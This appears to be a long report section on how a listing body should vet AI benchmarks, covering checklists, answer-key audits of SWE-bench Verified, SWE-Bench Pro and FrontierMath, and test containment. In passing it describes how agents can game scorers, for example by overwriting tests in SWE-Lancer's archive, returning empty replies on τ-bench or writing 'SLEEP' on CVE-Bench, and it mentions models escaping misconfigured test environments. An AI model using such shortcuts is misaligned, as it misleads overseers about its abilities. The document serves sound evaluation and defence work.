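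Unusual uses remain a problem. A clinic that screens messages in Welsh may find no tool approved for that purpose, even if a listed tool would work. The listing body should mark such cases "not assessed" so that nobody mistakes them for rejections, but the clinic still has to test the tools itself or hire someone who can. For users like this, use-limited approval is little more useful than an open register with good documentation.

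Toolmakers will want approvals worded as broadly as possible, since broad wording brings more users. An approval for "assessing the safety of chatbots" excludes almost no uses. The listing body could guard against such vague approvals by requiring every approved use to name a conclusion that evidence could contradict, such as "model A refuses more of these requests than model B".

The limits also have to stay with the tool when people pass it on. Programmers adopted the four-fifths rule from American hiring law without its exceptions, and a consultancy could likewise tell a client that it used "an approved benchmark" without saying what it was approved for. The listing body could require anyone who cites the approval to state the permitted conclusion in the same sentence.

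## Whether code, documents, review and maintenance records predict a sound tool

Even for a narrow use, a listing body has to judge a tool from the evidence it can obtain. Most checklists for benchmarks rely on the same four kinds of evidence: code that outsiders can audit, a published account of the method, review by people other than the makers, and a record of maintenance. Each takes less time to inspect than the benchmark's questions, but a tool can do well on all four and still give wrong results.

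### What an audit of the code can find

A reviewer who audits a benchmark's code checks how it presents tasks, how it scores answers, what other software it needs and what the model can reach while the benchmark runs. The last check matters most for AI agents, which can run commands and change files. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a serious fault of this kind in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. SWE-Lancer stored its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive that the agent could reach. Anyone can list and overwrite the files in such an archive without the password, so an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without completing any jobs.

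Reading the code can also show that a scorer checks too little. KernelBench measures how well models write kernels, small programs for graphics processors. Its scorer runs each kernel on random inputs and compares the output with that of a correct version, but it varies only the inputs' values, not their shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a set of kernels and found that this limited testing overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

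Other faults are easier to find by running the code. τ-bench tests whether an agent can handle customers' requests while following an airline's or a shop's rules. In 38% of the airline tasks the request is impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the rules, and the agent passes if it leaves the database as it was. An agent that returns only empty replies therefore scores 38%, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%. If the useless agent also recites the entire database, it passes another 2% of the tasks, because the scorer only checks whether the right text appears somewhere in the reply. A reviewer can easily try agents like these on almost any benchmark.

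An audit of the code won't reveal an error in the answer key, and it can miss changes outside the code. OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate a computer, includes some tasks that use live websites. By 2025, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section, although the benchmark's own code had no new bug. The broken tasks lowered one leading agent's score in that section by 28 points.

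A maker can meet a requirement for public code without helping anyone check the tool, for example by releasing a scorer but not the prompts and settings used to produce the published results.

### What a published method can show

A paper on a benchmark should explain what property the makers meant to measure, where the questions came from, who labelled the answers and how often the labellers agreed. A reviewer can use the paper to spot a name that implies broader coverage than the questions provide, a missing baseline, or comparisons too noisy to support their conclusions. For example, if one model scores 74% and another 71% on a single run each, and repeated runs of the same model vary by four points, the ranking could easily reverse the next time.

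In AI 800-3, a 2026 report on the statistics of benchmark results, NIST recommends analysing results with generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate the difficulty of the questions along with the ability of the language models. NIST applied this method to 22 leading language models and three common benchmarks, and reports that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method can't correct for a wrong answer key, however, and scores on a benchmark with many errors in its key can still have a very small margin of error.

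The main weakness of a published method, and of a checklist that makers complete themselves, is that readers have to trust the makers to have done what they describe. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) propose a scheme for scoring benchmarks and assess their own scheme as an example. They answer "yes" to having documented their assumptions about values but leave the justification blank. They also answer "yes" for an installation file and an automatic code check that they planned to add on publication. These are minor lapses by people who care about documentation, and a maker in a hurry to get listed could do much worse.

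*Automating ML for Science* (2026) contains a more useful self-assessment. It introduces AGENT4SCI, a test of whether AI agents can improve on published scientific results, and assesses it against each part of the checklist by Zhu and colleagues. It cites the section containing the evidence for most claims and acknowledges that the main gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers. A reviewer could check the self-assessment fairly quickly, but no one independent of the makers has yet done so.

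### What independent reviewers look at

Reuel and colleagues give a benchmark full marks for peer review if a journal or conference has accepted its paper, partial marks for a workshop, and some credit for a paper still under review. But conferences don't usually expect reviewers to run the code or read every question. SWE-bench appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, even though incorrect repairs can pass its tests.

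A listing body should find out what the reviewers examined. An expert who answered 50 of the tool's questions without seeing the answer key, then compared their answers with it, provides much better evidence than three people who read only the paper. The listing body should also find out who chose the reviewers, because a maker can get a favourable "external review" from friends.

Kaye and Dixon would have publishers disclose who paid for a benchmark, but reviewers also need to know who has seen its answers. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for its development, but Epoch did not disclose this until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on it for its o3 model. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch acknowledged that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch had not consistently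 told the mathematicians who wrote the problems. He also said that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, except for a set Epoch held back, and had verbally agreed not to train on them.

None of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a company can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by testing several versions of a model and announcing the one that scores highest. Outsiders comparing o3 with a competitor's model needed to know that only one of the companies had seen the problems.

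A rule against funding by AI companies would exclude some good benchmarks, since expert questions are expensive and few others will pay for them. The listing body could instead require the maker to answer five questions:

- Who paid for the work?
- Who owns the questions?
- Which AI companies can see the questions, and which can see the answers?
- Can a funder delay or prevent publication of anything?
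- Has the maker kept some questions from every funder?

None of BetterBench's 46 criteria covers whether AI companies funded a benchmark or had access to its answers. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (Hawks, von Laszewski and colleagues, 2025) presents criteria for scientific benchmarks, developed for MLCommons, an engineering consortium that also makes benchmarks. Those criteria don't cover funding or access either. Under either scheme, a benchmark maker would lose no points for secretly taking money from a company whose models it tests.

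### Secret test sets

Keeping some questions secret reduces contamination. In August 2026, NIST launched a programme based on this principle, called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the programme will let developers and researchers test models on unseen data in a closed environment, starting with models that analyse images in three fields, including quantum science.

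Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the questions, and the published checklists handle this conflict differently. Reuel and colleagues give full marks for data that evaluators can use even if it isn't public, but they designed their scheme for public benchmarks and leave private ones to future work. Hawks and colleagues expect open access to the data, so a secret test set would probably lose a point. Zhu and colleagues recommend both publishing the data and guarding against contamination, which leaves the maker to find a compromise.

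As a compromise, the listing body could have an expert read a random sample of the questions under a confidentiality agreement. If 5% of the answers in a large test are wrong, a sample of 60 questions will include at least one with a wrong answer about 95% of the time. The expert could then read more questions to estimate how many answers are wrong.

The maker can also divide the questions at random and publish half. Suppose a model gets 80% on 200 public questions and 65% on 200 secret ones. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 24 points, which is good evidence that the model has seen the public half or something very close to it. Outsiders can check the public half for errors, and if the split was random, the secret half should have a similar error rate.

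The label "secret" can also be misleading. An evaluator who tests a commercial model over the internet sends every question to the developer's servers, where the developer may be able to keep a copy. After a few rounds, the companies with a reason to study the test may have it, even if nobody else does. The entry should therefore state which companies' models have already been tested and under what agreement about keeping records.

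### What maintenance records show

To judge a tool's maintenance, reviewers look at the dates of code changes, how its developers handle reported faults, and whether there is anyone to contact. These records can show that a project has been abandoned, which is a serious problem for a benchmark like OSWorld that depends on other people's websites. But like the OECD's two-year rule, they measure activity more than quality.

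Two of BetterBench's three maintenance criteria can be met with little work. A benchmark gets 15 points for recent upkeep if its makers changed the main code within the past year and an automatic check succeeded, or if they state the date they last checked that the code works. Reuel and colleagues ask makers not to change that date without repeating the check, but readers can't tell whether makers comply. A benchmark also gets 15 points for responding to users if it has no unresolved fault reports. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean the benchmark works well or that hardly anyone uses it.

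A reviewer could learn more by checking how the maker handled a few real faults that users reported than by counting unresolved reports. It is a good sign if the maker corrected the answer, explained the change and recalculated the affected scores. Some makers close such reports without changing anything, and a count would make them look just as conscientious.

### How BetterBench works

Reuel and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, describe BetterBench as the first structured scheme for scoring the quality of AI benchmarks in general. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers, AI developers, benchmark makers, users and researchers, and studied benchmarks in other fields, such as transistor design and bioinformatics. They kept only the criteria that a benchmark's maker can control and that they and the interviewees agreed on. The full scoring guide contains 46 criteria in four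 groups.

| Stage | Criteria | An example | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | The makers define the property they test | 10.8 |
| Implementation | 10 | A program reproduces the published results | 6.2 |
| Documentation | 19 | The makers describe the benchmark's limitations | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | 3 | The makers list a contact person | 9.6 |

On each criterion, a benchmark gets 15 points for meeting it fully, 10 for meeting it partly, 5 if its makers mention the issue without dealing with it, and 0 otherwise. Reviewers leave out criteria that don't apply. The guide is generous in places. For example, it gives 10 points to makers who name the property under test without defining it, such as by writing only "this benchmark measures safety".

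Three of the authors first scored the same benchmark separately to find instructions that people might misread. At least two reviewers then assessed each of 24 benchmarks from its paper, website and code. They had to agree on a final score, and a third person was available to settle disputes but was never needed. Since the reviewers discussed their scores, their final agreement doesn't show how often they disagreed at first.

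The design score is the average of the 14 design criteria. The usability score is the average of the other 32, so documentation counts for more than half of it. Reuel and colleagues call a benchmark reasonably good in either respect if it scores at least 10, which means it partly meets the criteria on average. The 24 benchmarks averaged 8.7 for usability.

Their most worrying results concern replication and statistics. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run program for reproducing their published results, and another four had one that reproduced only some of them. Fourteen had neither repeated runs of the same model nor any measure of statistical uncertainty, so users couldn't tell whether a small difference between two models was real. Only three displayed the result of an automatic check on whether the latest version of the code worked.

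Reuel and colleagues left out several properties because their importance varies with context or because an outsider can't easily verify them. These include resistance to gaming (how hard it is to raise a score without improving the ability under test) and sensitivity to small improvements. They also left out construct validity, which they thought would need detailed work by specialists in each field. All three matter a great deal for a safety test, and a benchmark could score 15 on every criterion without having any of them.

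Reuel and colleagues describe BetterBench as a minimum check that can't establish whether a benchmark suits a specific use. Yet they also suggest that regulators could accept only benchmarks above a certain score as proof of compliance with the law. A regulator who did so would be using the score for a decision it can't support. Reuel and colleagues also warn that some criteria, such as involving subject experts, are harder to meet for researchers with less money and fewer connections. A compulsory threshold would therefore exclude some sound tools.

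The project has changed little in public since 2024. In September 2026 the BetterBench homepage still had an invitation to meet the team at NeurIPS 2024 in Vancouver, and still listed 24 assessed benchmarks. The site's database breaks down each benchmark's scores, and the team promises to update it over time. The number on the homepage may be out of date, but a visitor would have no reason to think that anyone had assessed a newer benchmark.

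### Averages and minimum requirements

Suppose a benchmark scores 15 on four criteria and 0 on a fifth. Its average is 12, above BetterBench's threshold of 10. That result is reasonable if the fifth criterion is a contact address, but misleading if it is the evaluation code, because users can't run the benchmark as its makers intended without it.

The same thing can happen under the full scheme. A benchmark without any public code would get 0 on about ten of the 32 usability criteria, including those on code comments and installation files. If it got full marks on the other 22, its usability score would be 10.3, and it would pass. Its implementation score alone would be 7.5, which might lead a reader to ask why.

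The shorter checklist that Reuel and colleagues give to benchmark makers has 40 items, 26 of them on usability. (The *BetterBench* abstract on the conference's website also gives 40 criteria, but 25 benchmarks instead of 24.) The benchmark without code would score 9.2 on this list and fail. Its result would depend on the number of documentation questions in the average, which has nothing to do with whether anyone can run the benchmark.

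Averaging scores also rewards makers for doing the easy things first. Adding a licence, a contact address, a quick-start guide, code comments and six other simple items could raise a usability score by up to 4.7 points without changing any question. Reuel and colleagues accept that makers could game the scheme this way, but argue that the benchmark would still be better than before. That is true of a single benchmark, but on a ranked list, a well-documented benchmark with wrong answers could overtake a sound one whose maker had spent the time checking the answer key.

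A listing body could avoid this by making some criteria compulsory, but it shouldn't do so for all of them. If a sound tool had a 98% chance of meeting each of 46 requirements, independently of the others, it would have only a 39% chance of meeting them all. With five requirements the chance would be 90%. The compulsory criteria should be those a tool must meet to be useful and to produce a score that can be trusted, such as access to the scoring method, a check of the answer key by someone other than its author and, for tests of agents, proof that the agents can't get at the answers. For the rest, users would learn more from the separate scores than from an average.

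### Newer checklists

The rubric by Hawks and colleagues covers machine-learning benchmarks in sciences such as physics and chemistry. It has six categories worth five points each: software, task description, data, performance metrics, a reference solution and documentation. A benchmark that averages at least 4.5 receives an MLCommons endorsement.

To reach that average, a benchmark can lose no more than three of its 30 points. One without any software would lose five and fail, so the high threshold partly acts as a minimum requirement. But a benchmark with scores of 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 2 would pass. In the metrics category, three points are for defining the metrics and two are for how well they capture a solution's performance. A benchmark with perfectly defined metrics that didn't capture performance at all could therefore lose only two points and still be endorsed. The five points for data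 depend on whether people can find, obtain, combine and reuse it and whether it has separate sets for training and testing, but not on whether the labels are correct.

Zhu and colleagues' checklist for agent benchmarks starts from two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability under test. *Outcome validity* means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. SWE-Lancer lacks task validity because an agent can pass without programming skill, and KernelBench lacks outcome validity because its scorer accepts faulty programs.

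The checklist turns these conditions into specific checks and adds a third group on how the makers report their results. For example, if a scorer searches for a phrase in the agent's reply, reviewers should check that it handles negatives, since a search for "refundable" might also accept "not refundable". If a language model judges the replies, there should be evidence that it is accurate and consistent and that it agrees with people. Reviewers should also look into strange results from trial runs. An agent that fails the easy tasks and passes the hard ones has probably met broken tasks or found a shortcut.

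Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, giving one point for each item a benchmark satisfied. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity and all ten with reporting. Eight were published without any acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design. The researchers then designed experiments to confirm the problems and measure their effects, as with the do-nothing agent on τ-bench. Such experiments show which faults make a benchmark unusable and which hardly matter. In WebArena, a test of how well agents use websites, the faults raised scores by only 1.4 to 5.2%.

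They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark of hacking skill. One kind of attack makes a database pause by giving it the command SLEEP. The scorer looked for that word in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing it where the command would never run. This had inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points. A second fault let agents reach a forbidden server by a shortcut, and blocking the shortcut lowered success rates by 10 points.

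| Checklist | What it covers | Rule for passing | What reviewers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetterBench | AI benchmarks in general | Average of 10 out of 15 | Read the paper, website and code |
| MLCommons rubric | Machine learning in science | Average of 4.5 out of 5 | Judge the benchmark's materials, including whether the code works unmodified |
| Zhu and colleagues | Benchmarks for AI agents | None | Read the materials, then confirm suspected faults by experiment |

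*Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) offers a longer list, of 55 checks, for tests of programming ability. It surveys 672 benchmarks and concludes that practice has lagged behind awareness of what makes a good benchmark. If so, another checklist may do little unless listing bodies or conferences enforce it.

Government guidance is mostly for evaluators and provides no score that a listing body could adopt, so the body would have to turn the advice into its own criteria. NIST describes its draft AI 800-2, on benchmark evaluations of language models, as a step towards voluntary practices. NAAIMES (2026), the best-practice document from the International Network, doesn't cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret its results, attacks on a model's safeguards, or tests of AI agents. Many of its practices apply to agents too, and it refers readers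 who test agents to NIST's draft and a protocol by METR, among other documents.

### Procedures and questionnaires

An assessment framework has no code to audit, so a reviewer needs other evidence that it works. The nearest equivalent of running the code is to have two teams apply the framework separately to the same AI system. Suppose the teams give the same answer to 16 of 20 yes-or-no questions, and each team answers "yes" 80% of the time. They would agree on 68% of the questions by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they score only about 0.38, so the questions probably need clearer wording.

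Two teams can also agree and both miss the same danger. To test for this, the listing body could give several teams a system with ten known risks and have half the teams use the framework while the rest follow their normal practice. If the teams using the framework found seven risks on average and the others found four, that would be some evidence that the framework helps. If both groups averaged four, the framework would be adding paperwork without helping teams find more risks.

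The published method should give the reason for each step and specify who should take part, since a form completed by the sales department may miss what an engineer would notice. The most useful independent review is a trial by an organisation that didn't write the framework and doesn't sell advice on using it. Maintenance matters when laws or AI systems change. For example, a questionnaire written for chatbots may have no question about what an agent can buy or delete.

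Flexible frameworks, such as NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon method, are harder to judge. Two hospitals could follow that method correctly and end up with very different tests, one good and one poor. A listing body could approve the method as a way to plan an assessment, but the approval couldn't cover the assessments people build with it.

An organisation can also complete a framework without learning anything from it. If every question accepts "yes, we have a process for this", the organisation can finish in an afternoon. Questions that require an example, such as the last risk the process found and what the organisation did about it, are harder to answer if it hasn't done the work.

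### Whether high scores or popularity go with fewer errors

Nobody appears to have published a study that scores benchmarks on a general checklist, has independent experts count the errors in them, and compares the scores with the error counts. Without one, there is no direct evidence that higher-scoring benchmarks contain fewer errors.

Reuel and colleagues found that benchmarks that scored well on design also tended to score well on usability, with a correlation of 0.69 across all 24. But the same reviewers gave both scores using the same scheme, and neither score measures errors. The correlation may show only that people who write one part of a benchmark carefully also write the rest carefully.

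The experiments by Zhu and colleagues come closer, because they confirmed that faults flagged by the checklist changed scores. This supports using a failed check as a reason to investigate. It is much weaker evidence about benchmarks that pass, since the researchers don't report a similar search for faults the checklist missed. They also chose the ten benchmarks from the 17 they studied when writing the checklist, so it was likely to fit them well. With only ten benchmarks, even if each had an error count, the correlation between checklist scores and errors would have to be stronger than about 0.63 to stand out from chance.

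The evidence on popularity is also thin. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, was one of the most widely used benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues assessed, and it scored lowest of the 24, at 5.5. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. Developers reported results on both for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 without mentioning the difference, and AISI included both in Inspect. The faulty benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined were popular too, since leading AI companies used them or they had won awards at conferences. Neither team compared popular benchmarks with a similar group of obscure ones, which might have been worse.

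Popularity can help expose a benchmark's errors, because more people have a chance to notice them, but it can also sustain itself. Epoch AI says it began its testing with GPQA Diamond and a set of mathematics problems because they were convenient to run, not yet saturated and already in frequent use. Those are sensible reasons for a project that compares many models, but each new user who chooses a benchmark this way makes it look better established without having checked it.

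The usual measures of popularity are also crude. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) warns that citations depend on a paper's age, where it appeared, the size of its field and research trends. GitHub stars are hard to compare because some makers published their code long after the paper. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of the influence and code quality of safety benchmarks, surveyed 42 people. Twenty said that better code made them more willing to cite a paper, and 14 said it made no difference. If people act as they say, citations may partly reflect good code. They would still be weak evidence that the answer key is correct, because few people check it before citing a paper.

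## How approved tools fail later and how lists correct themselves

Experts who read every question still miss faults, and a tool they judged correctly can become unreliable later. Both happened to SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test that OpenAI checked by hand in 2024 and stopped reporting scores for 18 months later.

### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of bugs that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix, which must pass the project's tests without the model seeing them. Programmers wrote many of those tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject other fixes that work. One test required a warning with the exact wording that the original programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model never saw.

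OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems. Three people separately rated each problem's description and tests from 0 to 3. OpenAI discarded a problem if any rater gave it a 2 or a 3, or reported another major fault. This removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for the new benchmark. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

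The correction mattered for safety because OpenAI used the benchmark as one of several tests of whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for autonomy under its Preparedness Framework. Tests that reject correct fixes make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that models had probably trained on the problems, which were public.

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of these problems had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required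 a detail that the description didn't state, such as a specific function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three that the original programmers had fixed together.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one, it recalled release notes naming the parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

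### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, a data company, had released the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, five months earlier. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes it as more realistic and resistant to contamination. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also adopted the benchmark for its public dashboard, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. OpenAI had found much less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in Verified, but audited its tests only after recommending it.

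The day after the recommendation, a forum post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the feature the model was supposed to add. The tests for one task required a wrong answer because the project had a bug at the time. A commenter who had audited the whole set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The commenter had told the maintainers and received no reply.

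OpenAI published its own audit in July. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation after about five months. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

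### How each audit chose its problems

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. OpenAI reported no similar review of the other 362, so 16.4% is a minimum for the whole benchmark. Reviewing problems that o3 often failed is a good way to find tests that are too strict, because strict tests make models fail. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be among the problems o3 solved.

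For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR instead had four maintainers from three of the projects review repairs that the automatic scorer had accepted. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. Maintainers also reject working code for reasons such as style, so the number of rejections doesn't show how many tests were faulty. But an audit of failed problems could not have found these cases.

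OpenAI could have narrowed the uncertainty with little extra work by also reviewing 50 of the other 362 problems, chosen at random. If none of the 50 had been faulty, OpenAI could have been 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the 362 were, which would have put the share of faulty problems in the full benchmark between 16% and about 21%.

An earlier outside review, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for Epoch AI, gave a much lower estimate. Brand and Denain read 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 suggested that 6% of the benchmark was faulty, and extending it to problems that only one or two systems had solved raised the figure to 10%. They had judged strictly so that their estimate would be an upper limit, yet OpenAI's minimum is well above it.

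The 30% for SWE-bench Pro is closer to a rate for the whole set, because the filter screened every task. It could still be too low, since nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the deeper review. Leading models reached 80.3% on the public set, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have lenient tests, and models may have passed others from memory.

Engineers later changed far more than 30% of the tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), released in October, describes an automated audit that flagged 387 of the 731 tasks. Engineers revised these until about 700 of the full set passed. Two further audits then flagged 200 tasks, of which the engineers repaired 68 and discarded 89. So 157 tasks still needed repair or removal after nearly all had passed the first audit. Over the whole project, the engineers repaired or removed 480 tasks, or 66%. The share that had been giving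 wrong results may be lower, because a team that is already editing a benchmark can also fix harmless wording.

### The correction of FrontierMath

Mathematicians had also reviewed every problem in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, which OpenAI funded. When Epoch AI arranged second reviews of a random subsample, reviewers found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and uses 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate.

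In 2026 Epoch AI began an AI-assisted review of its FrontierMath problems. On 11 May it posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. It released a second version a month later. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

OpenAI's audit of Verified covered an unrepresentative part of the benchmark, but Epoch's early check used a random subsample, which is the right way to estimate an error rate. Epoch's estimate was probably still low because the second reviewers missed errors in the problems they read. This is plausible because the problems can take a specialist several days to solve. A listing body that has a second expert read 60 questions may therefore count only the errors that expert is able to spot.

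The correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Epoch announcements reposted in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The first version was therefore still mostly reliable for ranking models, but anyone who had used it to decide whether a model was past a certain level of ability might have reached the wrong answer.

Epoch also publishes short verdicts on benchmarks. By September 2026 it had put the label "Flawed" at the top of Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, while leaving the results available. Visitors see the warning before the scores, which is better than most lists, which give no warning. But the page doesn't explain the label, and further down it repeats the old estimate that 5–10% of the problems are faulty. Visitors can't tell whether "Flawed" refers to the tests, to contamination or to both. A slightly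 longer label would make this clear, such as "Flawed: strict tests, known contamination, do not use to compare leading models".

### Four causes of failure

A listing body has to identify the cause of a failure before it can choose a remedy.

| Cause | Effect on scores | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | Too low if the scorer is strict, too high if it is lenient | Read tasks that models passed as well as ones they failed | Correct the items and publish a new version |
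| Contamination | Usually too high on tests of ability | Ask models to recall answers or unpublished details | Replace the questions |
| Saturation | Leading models bunch together near the top | Compare the best scores with their margins of error | Use a harder test for ranking |
| Changed code or settings | Can go either way | Re-run a model whose score is known | Restore the old code, or re-run the main models on the new code |

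Faulty items are usually already in the tool when the listing body approves it, so checking again a year later helps only if the second check is better than the first. The other three can make an approval wrong even if it was correct when given.

A benchmark's age does not reliably predict whether it is saturated. In the study by Akhtar and colleagues, 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, against 42.9% of those less than two years old, but *EvalSafetyGap* notes that the difference was not statistically significant. Benchmarks put together by experts lasted better, while keeping the test data private gave no measurable protection. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes evaluations built to last for years that saturated within months, and the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

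Faulty items can make saturation harder to recognise. If no model could legitimately solve the 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified, the highest legitimate score was 83.6%. A leading score of 80.9% appears to leave 19 points for improvement but may leave fewer than three.

Changes in code can affect scores just as much. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded the software that runs SWE-bench Verified, along with the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could process, and scores rose significantly on the same problems. Brand and Denain had earlier measured 33% for a version of DeepSeek R1 with their own tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with different ones. Settings matter even on simple question-and-answer tests. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a comparison in which one model's GPQA-Diamond score ranged from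 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

### Unsafe test environments

An evaluation can also do harm while it runs. In 2026 several developers disclosed that models under test had reached real organisations through misconfigured evaluations. A reviewer could not have predicted this from a benchmark's questions or answer key, because even a sound benchmark can be dangerous in some evaluators' setups.

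Listing bodies therefore need a criterion for containment as well as for accuracy. The maker should state what the test needs to access outside its environment, and reviewers should refuse any access the test doesn't need. In the entry, the listing body should tell evaluators to keep the environment closed by default, confirm that it is closed before each run, and name someone who will watch the run and can stop it. The entry should also include a contact for outsiders who notice a problem. Evaluators control the setup, so the listing body can't guarantee any of this by approving the tool. But it can require evaluators to report every incident as a condition of use. If the maker changes the environment, it can also suspend the entry until someone has checked the environment again.

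Some of these precautions also make scores more reliable. Epoch blocks network access when it runs SWE-bench Verified so that models can't look up the answers, which also limits what a model could damage. Tests that use live websites are harder to contain. Black and colleagues recommend stored copies of the sites to keep results stable, and these would also help with containment.

### Error reports and repeat reviews

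Error reports are the easiest means of correction, provided someone answers them. The commenter who audited SWE-bench Pro got no reply, but other people acted on the complaints. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a revised version whose makers gathered 119 publicly reported tasks and revised 102, of which 75 had tests too narrow. Epoch went further and set up an error-bounty programme for FrontierMath. A listing body could accept reports itself, publish each one beside the tool's entry after a fixed period, and note whether the maker had responded.

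Complaints can give a lopsided picture of a tool's faults, though. Developers want high scores on coding tests, so they have good reason to report a test that rejects working code and little reason to report one that accepts bad code. That may be part of why overly narrow tests dominate the reported tasks in SWE-bench Pro, while the audit of 100 random tasks mostly found lenient tests. Low scores suit developers better on a test of dangerous knowledge, so if the answer key marks a correct answer as wrong, the companies that see the error most often have the least reason to report it.

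A listing body therefore has to look for unreported faults, and AI models have made this much easier. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a procedure for auditing agent benchmarks in which one AI agent gathers the task's instructions, records of past attempts and users' complaints into a report. For each defect, the procedure produces a label, the evidence and, where possible, a proposed repair, which the maintainers can accept or refuse. One minimum requirement is that a known correct solution must run reliably within the benchmark's time and memory limits. The procedure found defects in 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and the maintainers released the repairs they accepted as version 2.1.

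Such audits can also find problems that careful human reviewers missed. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor used Claude to check a benchmark whose tasks had each received an average of three hours of human review. Claude gave 15 tasks low marks for test coverage, and Gabor confirmed problems in 13 of them.

AI auditors also make mistakes, so a person still has to confirm each flag. An auditor may flag a faulty task for the wrong reason and miss the real fault. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* cites a test of such auditors in which counting every flag on a faulty task as a success overstated the share of faults found by up to 54 percentage points.

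Fixed dates are a poor guide to when a tool needs another review. A listing body could review each tool at least once a year, and sooner if the best score exceeds 80%, scores jump without an obvious cause, someone confirms a serious error, or the maker changes the code. Each review should randomly sample both the tasks that leading models pass and those they fail, so that reviewers can estimate the error rate for the whole tool.

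### Notices and delisting

Correcting a tool doesn't correct the decisions people have already based on it. Epoch's notice of 11 May was useful because it warned visitors a month before the corrected version was ready. But a web notice reaches only people who return to the page, and a company that ran the test in March may never return. The listing body could invite users to leave an address when they download a tool, and write to them when it learns of a serious problem. The message should list the affected versions and state whether scores were too high or too low, by roughly how much, and whether users need to run the test again. The same message should go to other lists and dashboards that copied the recommendation.

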